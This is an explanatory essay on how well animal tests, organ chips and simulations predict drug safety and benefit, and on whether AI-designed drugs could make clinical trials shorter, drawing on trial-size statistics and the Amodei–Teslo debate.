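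*A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans* (Liu and Fan, 2026) found the same imbalance in a much larger set of 7,565 drugs, using two commercial databases. Liu and Fan, who work at Johnson & Johnson, calculated how much a finding in animals multiplies the odds of the same harm in people. For small-molecule drugs, the figure was 16.1 for neutropenia, a shortage of infection-fighting white blood cells. For "hepatotoxicity", a vague label for many kinds of liver damage, it was only 2.2 across drugs of all types. If a drug had a 5% chance of causing each problem, seeing that problem in animals would raise the chance of neutropenia to 46% but the chance of liver damage to only 10%. For most harms, a clean result in animals hardly changed the odds.

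Some human side effects are also hard to detect in animals. Psychiatric problems made up 5.4% of the human side effects of small-molecule drugs in Liu and Fan's data, but less than 1% of the findings in animals. A weakness of the databases is that Liu and Fan had to treat unreported harms as if they had not happened.

Animal tests did worse at predicting the side effects of cancer drugs. *Pre-clinical animal models are poor predictors of human toxicities* compared 108 of these drugs and concluded that animals did not accurately predict side effects in Phase 1 trials. It cautions that these trials are small and many side effects occur in only a few patients, so later trials might give a more accurate picture.

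### Harms that animals missed, and harms they prevented

In 1993 researchers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B, to 15 patients in a trial planned to last six months. In the thirteenth week one patient's liver began to fail, and the researchers stopped the trial. Seven patients developed severe liver damage; five died, and two survived only because they received transplants. The drug had poisoned their mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce energy. Mice, rats, dogs and monkeys had shown no comparable damage. Scientists later found that human mitochondria have a protein that lets the drug in, while the mouse version of this protein does not reach the mitochondria.

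TGN1412, an antibody developed to treat leukaemia and autoimmune disease, acted much faster. In 2006 six healthy volunteers in London took it, and all six had a cytokine storm, a flood of immune signals that caused several organs to fail, though they survived. Monkeys had tolerated doses up to 500 times as high, according to FDA's progress report *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026). The antibody worked by activating immune cells through a protein called CD28, which the corresponding monkey cells lack.

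It was also a mistake to give the volunteers the drug about ten minutes apart, because doctors had no time to see how the first one reacted. Later calculations suggested that the starting dose was too high, enough to occupy about 90% of the CD28 on the volunteers' cells. Regulators now advise companies to leave more time between volunteers and to start such drugs at the lowest dose expected to have any effect.

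The deaths that animal tests prevent are much harder to count. One indication comes from 1937, when an American company sold a liquid antibacterial medicine without first testing it on animals. The medicine contained a poisonous solvent and killed about 100 people, many of them children. A simple test in rats would have revealed the danger. Congress passed a new drug safety law the next year, and US regulators required animal tests under it for decades.

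When an animal test shows that a drug is dangerous, the company drops it and nobody is hurt. Suppose 200 of 1,000 candidates would seriously harm people, and animal tests perform as they did in the IQ study. The tests would stop 96 harmful drugs and 128 harmless ones. The other 104 harmful drugs would enter trials, where doctors could discover the harm, and critics of animal testing could then cite those drugs as failures. But nobody would ever learn which of the 224 rejected drugs were dangerous, so defenders of animal testing couldn't prove that it had stopped any particular harmful drug.

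This also biases the published comparisons. They include only drugs that reached human trials, which leaves out most of the drugs that did worst in animals. Animal tests therefore probably catch more than 48% of serious harms, but the true share is unknown.

### How well animals predict benefit

Animal tests have a poorer record of predicting whether a drug will work. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) combined earlier reviews covering 367 treatments for 54 diseases. About half the treatments reached human studies, but only 5% won approval. Despite the low approval rate, positive animal results agreed with human results 86% of the time. Agreement was likely this high because many of the early human studies were small or poorly controlled and, like the animal studies, made treatments look better than they were.

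*From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* examined 1,257 studies of treatments for injuries in small rodents. About 20% led to human trials. Researchers could trace the outcomes of 83 of the drugs, and only three were new drugs approved for the injury studied.

Neither review shows how often the animals were misleading, since a treatment can also be dropped because nobody will pay for a trial. Some diseases are much easier to model in animals than others. The rats without ovaries are a fairly good model of osteoporosis because losing oestrogen thins their bones, as it does in many women. Mice don't naturally get Alzheimer's disease, so researchers give them human mutations that reproduce only part of it.

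### Human cells and organoids

Companies already use bacteria and cultured cells to test whether a drug damages DNA. The FDA reports that validated alternatives to animal tests exist for skin allergies and for impurities that cause mutations, but not yet for harm to a developing fetus or damage from long-term treatment.

Human liver cells are hard to use because they lose much of their normal gene activity within days on a flat dish. They last longer in small clumps called spheroids. Organoids, which grow from stem cells into tissue with some of an organ's structure, are more realistic than spheroids. But they usually have no blood supply and few immune cells, and they often resemble fetal tissue more than adult.

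The most convincing use of human tissue is in cystic fibrosis, where a faulty protein stops salt and water from moving normally through cells. Organoids made from a patient's gut swell if a drug repairs the fault, so doctors can try a drug on the organoids first. In 2017 the FDA approved the drug ivacaftor for 23 more mutations, mainly because it worked in laboratory cells carrying them. The agency could rely on this test because earlier trials had shown that patients improved when their mutation responded in it. Few other diseases have a laboratory test with such a clear link to patients' health.

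### The liver-chip study

An organ-on-a-chip keeps living cells under conditions closer to those in the body. Ewart, Apostolou and colleagues (2022) ran the largest published test of one, described in *Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human Liver-Chip for predictive toxicology*. Many of the researchers worked for Emulate, which makes the chip. The Liver-Chip has two tiny channels separated by a porous membrane. Liver cells grow on one side, and blood-vessel cells, immune cells and supporting cells grow on the other, while fluid carries the drug past them.

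The team tested 27 drugs on 870 chips over 20 weeks. Each chip received its drug for a week. They measured albumin, a protein that healthy liver cells make, and an enzyme that leaks out of damaged ones, and examined the cells under a microscope. The people dosing the chips and analysing the results did not know which drug was which. A drug counted as toxic if it harmed the cells at a concentration below 375 times the highest level found in patients' blood, counting only the drug not bound to proteins.

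| Test | Toxic drugs caught (sensitivity) | Non-toxic drugs cleared (specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| Chip, cells from one donor | 17 of 22 (77%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| Chip, cells from two donors | 13 of 15 (87%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| Spheroids | 9 of 19 (47%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |

The 87% sensitivity and 100% specificity that Emulate and the FDA often cite therefore come from 18 drugs, not 27. The 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from 61.5% to 96.0%. The specificity is even less certain because it is based on only three harmless drugs. A chip that wrongly flagged a third of all harmless drugs as harmful would still have about a 30% chance of classifying all three correctly.

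Ewart and colleagues also chose the cut-off of 375 after seeing the results, to catch as many toxic drugs as possible without a false alarm, which guaranteed the perfect specificity. This probably did not distort the sensitivity much, because an older cut-off and method of calculation still caught 12 of the 15 toxic drugs. The comparison with spheroids is less fair, because the team had added eight drugs that spheroids were known to predict poorly.

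The best evidence for the chip comes from seven pairs of chemically similar drugs, one toxic and the other much less so. In every pair, the more toxic drug did damage at a lower multiple of its level in patients. Fialuridine, the toxic drug in one pair, reduced albumin at or below the levels in patients' blood, while its harmless relative had no effect at 300 times the human level. Researchers might have detected the danger with the chip before the 1993 trial, although it is easier to choose a test for a drug already known to be toxic than for a new one.

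Ewart and colleagues write that a toxic result on the chip would mean a roughly 87% chance of toxicity in people. That confuses sensitivity, the share of toxic drugs that get a toxic result, with positive predictive value, the share of toxic results that are correct. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates are toxic to the liver, and the chip gives a toxic result for 87 of them and for 90 of the 900 harmless ones. Only 87 of the 177 drugs with a toxic result, or 49%, would harm people. A company that dropped all 177 would lose 90 drugs that were safe for the liver.

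Even a very good liver chip would prevent only a small share of drug failures. Ewart and colleagues estimate that liver damage causes 13% of trial failures due to safety, so a chip that caught 87% of these would prevent about 11% of safety failures. If safety accounts for 17% of all late-stage failures, as in the sample of 640 drugs, the chip would prevent about 2% of late-stage failures overall.

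Recent work has focused more on making the chips reliable than on testing many more drugs. In November 2025, scientists from the FDA, Emulate and the University of North Carolina listed problems in measuring common signs of liver damage on chips and suggested solutions. By April 2026, a liver chip had reached the final stages of FDA qualification, the process by which the agency decides whether any company may rely on a method for a stated purpose. Developers were also working on kidney chips, heart cells and a model of the tissues around a fetus.

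### Simulating how a drug moves through the body

Some animal studies measure how quickly the body removes a drug. Researchers can often estimate this with a physiologically based pharmacokinetic model, which represents the body as a set of organs connected by flowing blood. They measure how fast human liver cells break down the drug in a dish, scale the result up to a whole liver, and calculate:

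clearance = blood flow × liver capacity ÷ (blood flow + liver capacity)

Clearance is the volume of blood that the liver completely frees of the drug each hour. About 90 litres of blood flow through the liver each hour. If the liver cells could clear 10 litres an hour with unlimited blood flow, the actual clearance would be 90 × 10 ÷ (90 + 10) = 9 litres an hour. The full model adds similar equations for other organs and predicts the level of the drug in each one over time.

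If the dish measurement was wrong and the true capacity was only 5 litres an hour, clearance would be 4.7 litres an hour, and a volunteer's exposure to the drug would be almost twice what was expected. A tenfold safety margin would easily cover that error, and blood samples from the first volunteers would reveal it within days. Companies can therefore tolerate moderate errors in these models. The models are less reliable when a drug builds up in a tissue through a process missing from the equations.

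### Simulating the heartbeat

Heart-rhythm simulation is probably the strongest case for replacing an animal test with a computer. Each heartbeat depends on electrically charged particles flowing through channels in heart cells. A drug that blocks the wrong channel can cause a fatal rhythm. Researchers measure how strongly it blocks each main channel in cultured cells, then calculate how much current remains:

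remaining current = normal current ÷ (1 + drug concentration ÷ concentration that blocks half the current)

Researchers put a drug's measured effects on several ion channels into a model of a human heart cell to see whether the cell still resets properly between beats. They test several channels because the risk depends on which combination the drug blocks. Dofetilide, a heart drug, blocks a potassium channel called hERG and can cause dangerous rhythms. Verapamil also blocks hERG, so a test of hERG alone would make it look dangerous, but it blocks a calcium channel as well, which largely cancels the risk.

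In 2017, Passini and colleagues simulated the effects of 62 drugs on human heart cells and predicted the drugs' risk to human heart rhythm with 89% accuracy, compared with up to 75% in earlier studies on rabbits. The method works well because scientists had spent decades measuring the ion channels that control heart rhythm, and because a single heart cell contains most of the relevant biology. The simulation would not show that a drug slowly weakens the heart muscle or raises blood pressure by acting on the kidneys.

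### Predicting toxicity with AI

Some AI models are trained on earlier drugs to predict harm from a new drug's structure. The FDA's *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies*, published in April 2025, suggests using them to predict toxicity and unwanted immune reactions to antibodies, but gives no accuracy figures. One of the models it cites, CATMoS, was trained on the doses that kill rats. Such a model may reduce the number of rats used in testing, but its predictions will still reflect how rats respond to a drug, even where people respond differently.

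To predict whether a drug will harm people, an AI needs examples of drugs that did, and these are scarce because companies try hard to avoid harming people. The FDA says no comprehensive database of animal and human toxicity exists. It plans to build one, but by April 2026 it had done only the initial work. Even a finished database would lack human results for drugs that companies dropped after animal tests.

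General-purpose AI may help most by suggesting what to test for. Fialuridine resembles one of the building blocks of DNA, and mitochondria have their own DNA. A good AI might have identified the danger to mitochondria and proposed a long test in human liver cells, but researchers would still have needed to run it.

### Questions that need a whole body

| Question | Best method without animals | What it can miss |
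|---|---|---|
| Does the drug damage DNA? | Bacteria and cultured cells | Cancers that arise in other ways |
| Does it poison the liver? | Liver chips and spheroids | Damage that takes months or involves other organs |
| Could it disturb the heartbeat? | Channel tests and simulation | Slow damage to the heart |
| How fast does the body clear it? | Human liver cells and simulation | Unexpected build-up in a tissue |
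| Could it cause a cytokine storm? | Human blood cells | Reactions that depend on the choice of test |
| Could it harm a fetus? | Stem cells and tissue models, still in development | Most of pregnancy |
| Could it do something nobody has thought of? | None | – |

Unexpected harm is especially hard to detect without animals. A liver chip can reveal damage only to the liver, but a pathologist who examines a dog's tissues may find damage in an eye or an adrenal gland that nobody suspected. Some harm also involves several organs. The liver may turn a drug into a substance that injures the kidneys, or a drug may change a hormone that affects bone. Researchers can connect a few chips to imitate such effects, but they have to choose which organs to include.

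Human-cell tests can also be poor at predicting the reactions they are meant to detect. The FDA says tests on human blood can predict cytokine storms like the one TGN1412 caused. But a 2015 study it cites, by Vessillier and colleagues, found that a version of the test using whole blood predicted that reaction poorly.

### Permission and acceptance

In December 2022 Congress passed the FDA Modernization Act 2.0, which ended the legal requirement for animal tests before human trials. *New approach methodologies in neurotherapeutics development* explains that the act replaced a reference to tests on animals with the broader term "nonclinical tests". Companies may now submit evidence from cells, chips or computers instead, but the FDA may still decide that this evidence doesn't show that a drug is safe enough, and ask for an animal study. A company whose evidence is rejected could lose more time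 than it hoped to save, so it has good reason to do the animal tests anyway.

In its 2025 roadmap, the FDA aimed to make animal studies "the exception rather than the norm" within three to five years, starting with antibodies. In December 2025 the agency issued draft guidance under which companies can omit six-month monkey studies of many antibodies if they have a three-month study and a careful assessment of the remaining risk. In some cases they can shorten the monkey study further or skip it. This approach relies largely on cutting longer animal tests where experience suggests they add little, and it doesn't require a chip that can reproduce the results of a six-month monkey study.

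Draft guidance from March 2026 describes how developers can show that a new method is suitable for a particular purpose. They don't need formal qualification first, and the FDA will consider the results together with other evidence. On 21 September 2026, the agency also issued a rule to replace "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests" in its regulations, almost four years after Congress changed the law. The rule neither bans animal studies nor changes the standard of evidence, according to FDA (2026). Alongside the rule, the agency published 25 examples of new methods in use, which may help companies more than the change of wording. Congress has also considered a follow-up law, the FDA Modernization Act 3.0, which the campaign group Species Unite described as close to passing in *FDA Proposes Long-Awaited Drug Testing Update* (2026).

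NIH mainly influences academic research. In July 2025 it said it would stop issuing funding calls open only to animal studies, and in August it agreed to work with the FDA to validate alternatives. It can fund better methods but doesn't decide whether a drug may enter trials.

Britain published a strategy in November 2025 that sets dates for ending some animal tests, such as those for skin irritation. For drug development, it aims to reduce the use of dogs and monkeys by 2030 in studies of how the body handles a drug. An international group of 42 organisations, set up by the British research centre NC3Rs, is examining whether one species would be enough for some long-term safety studies.

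EU law already forbids an animal experiment if the EU recognises another method that can provide the result, according to *Revolutionizing transdermal drug delivery evaluation*. On 1 June 2026 the European Commission adopted a roadmap for phasing out animal tests in chemical safety assessments. Companies usually want to sell a drug in many countries, so if the FDA accepts a chip result but another regulator requires a dog study, the company still has to run it.

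### How much time would this save?

In Paul and colleagues' model, preclinical testing takes 12 of the 108 months before launch. Animal studies take up only part of those 12 months. A study with a month of daily dosing might take about six months, including earlier studies to choose the doses, examination of the tissues and the final report. The company also has to manufacture the drug for human use and prepare its application, and much of this work happens alongside the animal studies.

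| Change | Time saved | Share of 108 months |
|---|---|---|
| Cut a monkey study from six months to three | 0–3 months | 0–3% |
| Replace all animal safety studies before the first human dose | Perhaps 3–6 months | 3–6% |
| Eliminate the whole preclinical stage | 12 months | 11% |

These are rough estimates, and the second assumes that the replacement tests take only a few weeks. The third is an upper limit that no company could reach, because it would still have to make the drug and test it in some way. Even 12 months would be only 7% of the roughly 14 years from first idea to launch.

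Replacing animal studies would also save only a modest amount of money. According to the FDA, a typical antibody programme uses 144 monkeys, which can cost up to $50,000 each. At that price the animals cost $7.2 million, about 1% of the $650–750 million that the agency says it costs to develop an antibody.

Shortening long animal studies often saves no time. For the osteoporosis pill, a company could start a nine-month dog study when Phase 1 begins. With four more months for analysis, the results would be ready after 13 months, before an 18-month Phase 1 ended. But if better planning cut Phase 1 to six months, the company would have to wait another seven for the dog results before starting its year-long Phase 2. A reliable replacement for the dog study would then be much more valuable.

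## Would better drugs make clinical trials shorter?

Clinical trials have been getting longer. OpenAI puts the average at 89.8 months in 2014–2018, up from 83.1 months in 2008–2013. The FDA has cut its review time from 26.6 months to 9.9 since 1992, so slower reviews don't explain the increase.

Some people hope AI will design drugs that work so well that companies can test them much faster. Whether that is realistic depends on why trials are slow, which people publicly disagreed about in 2026.

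### Amodei and Teslo

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on the need to evaluate drugs that "barely work or ambiguously work". The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge trial to find out whether it does more good than harm. He says approval goes much faster when a drug works very well. He thinks AI could deliver decades of medical progress in five to ten years even if each drug took about a year from start to finish.

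In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out to Amodei that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Amodei replied that trials would go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast".

In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who co-founded a project to make trials more efficient, argues that the interview's one-year forecast rests on confusing a trial's chance of success with its speed. Better drugs would raise the chance of success, but a company that is sure of its drug must still sign up hospitals, recruit patients, ship vials and wait for the patients' bodies to respond.

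The distinction is sound, but Amodei's written argument depends on a third quantity, the size of the drug's effect, which largely determines how many patients a trial needs. A drug can be almost certain to work and still help only two patients in a hundred.

Amodei and Teslo disagree less about policy. In June 2026 Amodei repeated that drugs with larger effects would allow smaller and cheaper trials, but added that AI would overload the present system unless governments reformed it. Teslo also wants reform and thinks little will speed up without it.

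### Effect size and the number of patients

Suppose 10% of untreated patients have a heart attack within a year, and a drug lowers this to 8%. In a trial with 100 patients in each group, researchers would expect ten heart attacks in the untreated group and eight in the treated group. Luck alone could easily produce that difference or reverse it.

Researchers choose the size of a trial to limit two kinds of error. One is to conclude that a useless drug has an effect, and they usually accept a 5% chance of this, called the significance level. The other is to miss an effect that is real. The chance of detecting it is the trial's power, and a common choice is 80%, which means that one in five trials of a drug with exactly that effect would miss it. The number of patients needed is then:

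patients per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of untreated patients who have the event, and p₂ is the share on the drug. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The part in square brackets measures how much the results scatter by chance. For the heart drug:

2.8² × (0.09 + 0.0736) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 3,210 patients per group

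With that many patients, researchers would expect 321 heart attacks without the drug and 257 with it, a difference of 64. Chance typically shifts such a difference by about 23 in either direction, so chance alone would rarely produce a difference as large as 64.

If the drug instead lowered the rate from 10% to 2%, the trial would need only about 135 patients per group. The difference is four times as large, and the formula divides by the square of the difference, so the trial shrinks by a factor of more than 20.

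Past drugs with unusually strong effects support Amodei's argument. In the first trial of imatinib, a pill for a chronic leukaemia, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients who took a high enough dose. The FDA approved it in May 2001, less than three years after the first patient took it. Sofosbuvir, for hepatitis C, was approved less than five years after human trials began. In one of its main trials, all 327 patients took the drug along with two older ones, and 90% had no detectable virus 12 weeks after treatment ended. The trial had no placebo group, because the cure rate was well above anything doctors had seen with the older drugs alone.

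Both drugs took much less than the usual eight to ten years, but still several times as long as Amodei's one year. It helped that doctors could see the benefit within weeks or months, which they could not do with a strong drug for a slower disease.

### Waiting for fractures

Teslo's main example is osteoporosis, where tests in rats without ovaries are good predictors of which drugs will work. Teslo reports that 83.7% of Phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with an average of 57.8% across all diseases. Yet these trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion. Few companies are willing to pay for one, and Teslo counts only two candidate drugs for the disease in late-stage development.

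Teslo's trial length is about right, but the number of patients is high for a typical trial. *Endpoints for geroscience clinical trials* gives 5,000 to 10,000 women followed for three to five years, and the FDA (2025) says that fracture trials can take two to five years. Dennis Black, who has pooled data from many of them, described a five-year trial of 10,000 people in Healio's *Endpoints beyond fracture promise to facilitate shorter trials, new osteoporosis research* (2021). Teslo's upper figure fits odanacatib, which Merck tested in more than 16,000 women. But the two main trials of romosozumab, the newest approved drug, had 11,000 participants between them, according to *Proxy Praxis*, a longer account of the same problem from the Washington think tank IFP.

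The success rate is harder to interpret. The 57.8% average matches Chancellor's figure for 2011–2020, but few osteoporosis drugs have ever reached Phase 3, so the 83.7% must come from a small number of programmes. Several of those drugs also belonged to chemical families that had already worked in patients, so testing in rats may not fully explain the high success rate.

Even with these corrections, the osteoporosis example shows that companies can be fairly confident in a drug and still need a very large trial. It is weaker evidence against Amodei's view, because most osteoporosis drugs have only moderate effects. Suppose 2% of untreated women break a hip within three years. A drug that prevents 40% of these fractures would need a trial with about 3,900 women per group, while one that prevents 90% would need about 520 per group.

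The osteoporosis drug teriparatide had such a strong effect that its benefit was clear even though its trial ended early. Eli Lilly tested it in 1,637 women who had already broken bones in the spine. New spinal fractures occurred in 14% of women on placebo and 5% of those on the dose now on sale. By the formula, detecting a difference that large takes only about 160 women per group. Lilly had planned a three-year trial but stopped it after a median of 21 months because a long study in rats had found bone tumours.

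A stronger drug could also shorten the wait, a possibility that Teslo's argument leaves out. The number of fractures in a trial depends on how many women take part and how long doctors follow them. If Merck had a drug that prevented 90% of hip fractures, it could still enrol 3,900 women per group and, in principle, have enough fractures after about five months instead of three years.

In practice, five months would probably be too short. A bone drug needs time to strengthen the skeleton, so little of its benefit would show in the first months. Doctors would also want to know whether the benefit lasted, since patients may take the drug for years. Since December 2025 the FDA has accepted bone density in place of fractures, but even that is measured as the change in each woman's bones over 24 months.

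The delay is worse for drugs meant to prevent a disease that develops slowly. People who will show signs of Alzheimer's disease next year already have years of damage in their brains. A drug that stopped the damage from starting might do nothing for them, and a one-year trial would make it look useless, however many people took part. Teslo considers ageing the extreme case, where results could take decades to appear.

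Competition from older drugs also makes trials larger, as Mary Bouxsein, a bone researcher at Harvard, pointed out for osteoporosis in 2008. Giving a placebo to women at high risk may be unethical, so researchers may have to test a new drug against an old one. If the old drug lowers hip fractures from 2% to 1.2%, and the new one lowers them to 0.2%, the trial needs about 1,090 women per group. Comparing the same new drug with a placebo would take half as many.

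Slow trials also affect which drugs companies try to develop. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research that estimated that bringing a drug to market one year sooner would raise investment in drugs of that kind by 7–23%. If AI improved drugs for every disease equally but trials stayed slow, companies would have reason to concentrate on diseases where trials produce results quickly.

### Harms that a small trial would miss

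A trial must also show that a drug is safe, and a stronger benefit does not make harm easier to find. Statisticians use an approximation called the rule of three. If none of n patients has a particular side effect, researchers can be 95% confident that the true risk is below about 3 ÷ n. With no cases among 300 patients, they can rule out only risks above about 1%. If the risk were exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no cases among 300 patients would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

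A strong drug that needs only a small trial to prove its benefit therefore leaves more doubt about its safety.

| Events fall from 10% to | Patients needed per group | Risk of an unseen harm could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 3,210 | 1 in 1,070 |
| 5% | 430 | 1 in 140 |
| 2% | 135 | 1 in 45 |

A 1 in 45 risk of something like liver failure might be acceptable in a drug for a fatal cancer, but it would be far too high in a pill that millions of fairly healthy people take every day. For long-term drugs that treat conditions that aren't life-threatening, international guidelines call for about 1,500 people to have taken the drug before approval, including 300 to 600 for six months and at least 100 for a year. A company that proved such a drug's benefit in 270 patients would still have to treat more than a thousand others.

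The rule of three applies to harms that no patient in the trial experiences. It is even harder to detect that a drug makes a common problem slightly more common. Suppose 1.5% of patients would have a stroke during the trial anyway, and the drug raises this to 2%. By the sample-size formula, researchers would need about 10,800 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

Odanacatib met its efficacy goals in Merck's trial of more than 16,000 women, but a later analysis of the data showed that it increased the risk of stroke, and Merck abandoned the drug after a 12-year programme. A trial of about 1,000 women, just large enough to prove that an excellent drug prevents hip fractures, would very probably have missed a small increase in strokes.

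Some harms also take years to appear. Alendronate, a common osteoporosis tablet, went on sale in the United States in 1995. About ten years later, doctors began to report unusual thigh bone fractures, mostly in women who had taken alendronate or similar drugs for several years. A one-year trial would not have revealed this problem, however many women took part.

Amodei expects AI to make drugs safer as well as more effective. Safer drugs would fail less often and hurt fewer people. But researchers would need just as many patients to show that a drug is safe, because they have to observe enough people to show that harm doesn't occur. Some of this evidence can come from monitoring patients after approval, as doctors do now, if society accepts more uncertainty when the drug first goes on sale.

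### A modest effect and a quick answer

The RECOVERY trial shows that a drug doesn't need a large effect for researchers to test it quickly. British researchers set up the trial in March 2020 to compare treatments for people in hospital with COVID-19, and the first patient joined nine days after they drafted the plan. One treatment was dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors had used for other diseases for about 60 years.

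The trial assigned 2,104 patients to dexamethasone and compared them with 4,321 who received only usual care. After 28 days, 22.9% of the patients on dexamethasone had died, compared with 25.7% of the others. The researchers announced the result on 16 June, less than three months after the first patient joined.

The formula gives about 3,700 patients per group for a difference that small. RECOVERY could recruit its patients in weeks because the hospitals were full of people with the same disease. Staff had little extra work, filling in one short online form for each patient. Every patient's main result was known within 28 days.

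If the same drug had lowered deaths by the same amount over five years, the trial would have taken more than five years. A trial of a drug that prevented nearly all the deaths would have needed far fewer patients, but that would have saved only some of the weeks spent recruiting. The researchers would still have had to wait to see who survived.

RECOVERY had advantages that many trials lack. Dexamethasone's side effects were already well known, so the researchers did not need to test a new drug's safety. For most diseases, researchers could not find thousands of patients in a few weeks, and doctors and officials were unusually willing to cooperate. Still, the trial supports Teslo's claim that much of the usual delay comes from how people organise trials, which a better drug would not change.

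### Where the time goes

Phase 2 and 3 trials outside cancer took an average of 146 days from the final plan to the first patient's first visit, another 852 days until the last patient's last visit, and then 60 days for staff to complete and check the data. These averages, from a research centre at Tufts University, appear in *The State of Clinical Trials* (2025), slides from a meeting held by CTTI, a partnership of the FDA and Duke University.

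The 852 days include recruiting, treating and following patients. These stages overlap because the first patients begin treatment long before the last ones join. IQVIA's recent figure for recruitment, 16.3 months, can be used to divide the total roughly between recruitment and the remaining time.

| Part of the trial | Average length | Would a stronger drug shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | 5 months | Slightly, if the trial needs fewer hospitals |
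| Recruiting | About 16 months | Yes, because it needs fewer patients |
| Treating and following the last patient | About 12 months | Only if the benefit shows sooner |
| Completing and checking the data | 2 months | Slightly |

The two sources cover different trials, so the middle rows are estimates. Cancer trials take longer, averaging 1,327 days between the first and last visits.

Setting up a trial and closing it down take about seven months in total. To finish even one trial within a year, a company would have to recruit the patients, treat them and see the results in the other five months. Completing all three phases in one year would require much faster administration as well as an excellent drug.

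A smaller trial would help with one of the worst delays, getting enough hospitals to take part. Friends of Cancer Research's *Fast to Start, Slow to Scale* surveyed eight drug companies about their main cancer trials between 2020 and 2025. In the United States, the first hospital was ready a median of 124 days after the final plan, but opening three-quarters of the planned sites took another 309 days. The companies blamed slow budget negotiations, repeated reviews by local committees and a lack of staff. A company that needed 270 patients could manage with a few of the quicker hospitals.

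Trials have instead been getting bigger. Between 2015 and 2025, according to CTTI, the average number of patients in a main Phase 3 trial rose by 23%, from 597 to 737, while the number of sites rose by 63%, from 65 to 106. The number of planned medical procedures grew from 187 to 301. Since the average trial has only 737 patients, the giant osteoporosis trials are unusual, and many companies would save less by shrinking a trial than Merck could have.

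Teslo thinks AI tools already help "at the margins" by drafting documents for regulators, choosing hospitals, matching patients to trials and handling data. Drafting has probably sped up the most. The drug maker Novo Nordisk says Claude can draft a clinical study report, the document that describes a trial's results, in about ten minutes instead of more than ten weeks. People still have to check the draft, and the report comes at the end of the trial, so this saves weeks out of nearly three years.

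Recruiting offers more room for improvement. In a randomised comparison at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals around Boston, staff used a language model to search medical records for people who could join a heart failure trial. They enrolled 35 patients, while staff who searched by hand enrolled 19 from a similar number of records. The numbers are small, but if the method worked as well everywhere, it could cut the 16 months of recruiting nearly in half. *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials—and the Business of Pharma* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a start-up, Formation Bio, that uses AI to speed up trials. There is still little public evidence that such tools have shortened whole trials.

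Better planning might save time too. Among Phase 3 trials from 2018 to 2021, 82% needed at least one substantial change to the plan after it was finalized, and each change can send the trial back to review committees. AI could prevent some of these changes by identifying in advance rules that would exclude too many patients.

If AI halved the recruiting time and eliminated the administrative work at the start and end, the average trial would fall from about 35 months to 20. Twelve of those 20 months would be the last patient's treatment and follow-up. AI can't shorten those 12 months by working faster, but a drug that acts sooner might.

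### Trials that teach and trials that confirm

Teslo also argues that large Phase 3 trials mainly confirm whether a drug works and is safe enough to sell, while small early trials can teach researchers how a drug behaves in the body and how the disease responds.

For the osteoporosis drug, a teaching trial might enrol 30 women for three months. Researchers could take repeated blood samples and a few small bone samples to see whether the drug reached its target and which cells responded. If the drug did nothing, they might learn whether the dose was too low or the target was wrong. Too few of the women would break bones in three months to show much about the drug's effect on fractures, but the researchers could use what they learned to design a better drug.

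Teslo, like Koller, thinks that AI lacks data on human biology. Teslo argues that these data can come only from trials in people, so AI can improve only as fast as researchers run them. Ten years is enough time for six rounds of designing and testing if each takes 18 months, or 20 if each takes six months.

Teslo argues in another essay for Asimov Press that faster trials and better ideas reinforce each other, because every trial can supply information for the next idea. Teslo is replying to critics who say that easier trials would turn biotechnology into a casino, in which companies test more drugs on patients and hope that a few work. Teslo's answer is good if companies collect detailed data and share them, but others learn little from a company that records only whether its drug failed and keeps the reasons secret.

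The two purposes often overlap. RECOVERY was a confirmatory trial, but it also showed which patients to treat. Dexamethasone lowered the death rate among patients on ventilators from 41.4% to 29.3%, but did not benefit patients who needed no extra oxygen. A small trial could not have shown this reliably. Some of the data about people that AI most needs may therefore come only from large trials.

### Could a more capable AI learn from fewer patients?

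In the comments at Asimov Press, a reader of Teslo's essay objected that it discusses the wrong kind of AI. Today's specialised models need a great deal of data, the reader argued, but an AI as capable as the best researchers would by definition need no more than they do. It might also invent faster ways to get data, such as accurate simulations or organs grown from a patient's own cells. The reader thinks human trials might take only a couple of years if the AI could cure a disease in a system that produced results 100 times as fast as a trial, and be 99% certain that the result would carry over to people.

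Another commenter doubted that John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the last century, would have been better at discovering drugs than an average pharmaceutical scientist today. Someone replied that von Neumann would have looked for better methods, and that his work on computers has helped drug developers ever since. That reply is a reasonable objection to Teslo, who mostly considers how AI would fit into trials as people run them now.

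Researchers also wouldn't need thousands of patients to show that a true cure works. Suppose only 5% of patients with a chronic disease normally recover within six months, and all of the first ten who take a new drug recover. If the drug did nothing, the chance of this would be 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. But a side effect that affects a quarter of all patients would still have about a 6% chance of not appearing in any of the ten, so researchers would have to treat many more people before they could call the drug safe.

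The 99% certainty would also need evidence. By the rule of three, an AI would have to be right about 300 drugs in a row before anyone could be 95% confident that it was wrong less than 1% of the time. Waiting for 300 of its own drugs to finish trials could take many years. It would be quicker to have the AI predict the results of trials already under way, since hundreds report every year. Unlike with old trials, the AI could not already have seen the results. Its record on ordinary drugs might still be a poor guide to its accuracy on a new kind of treatment.

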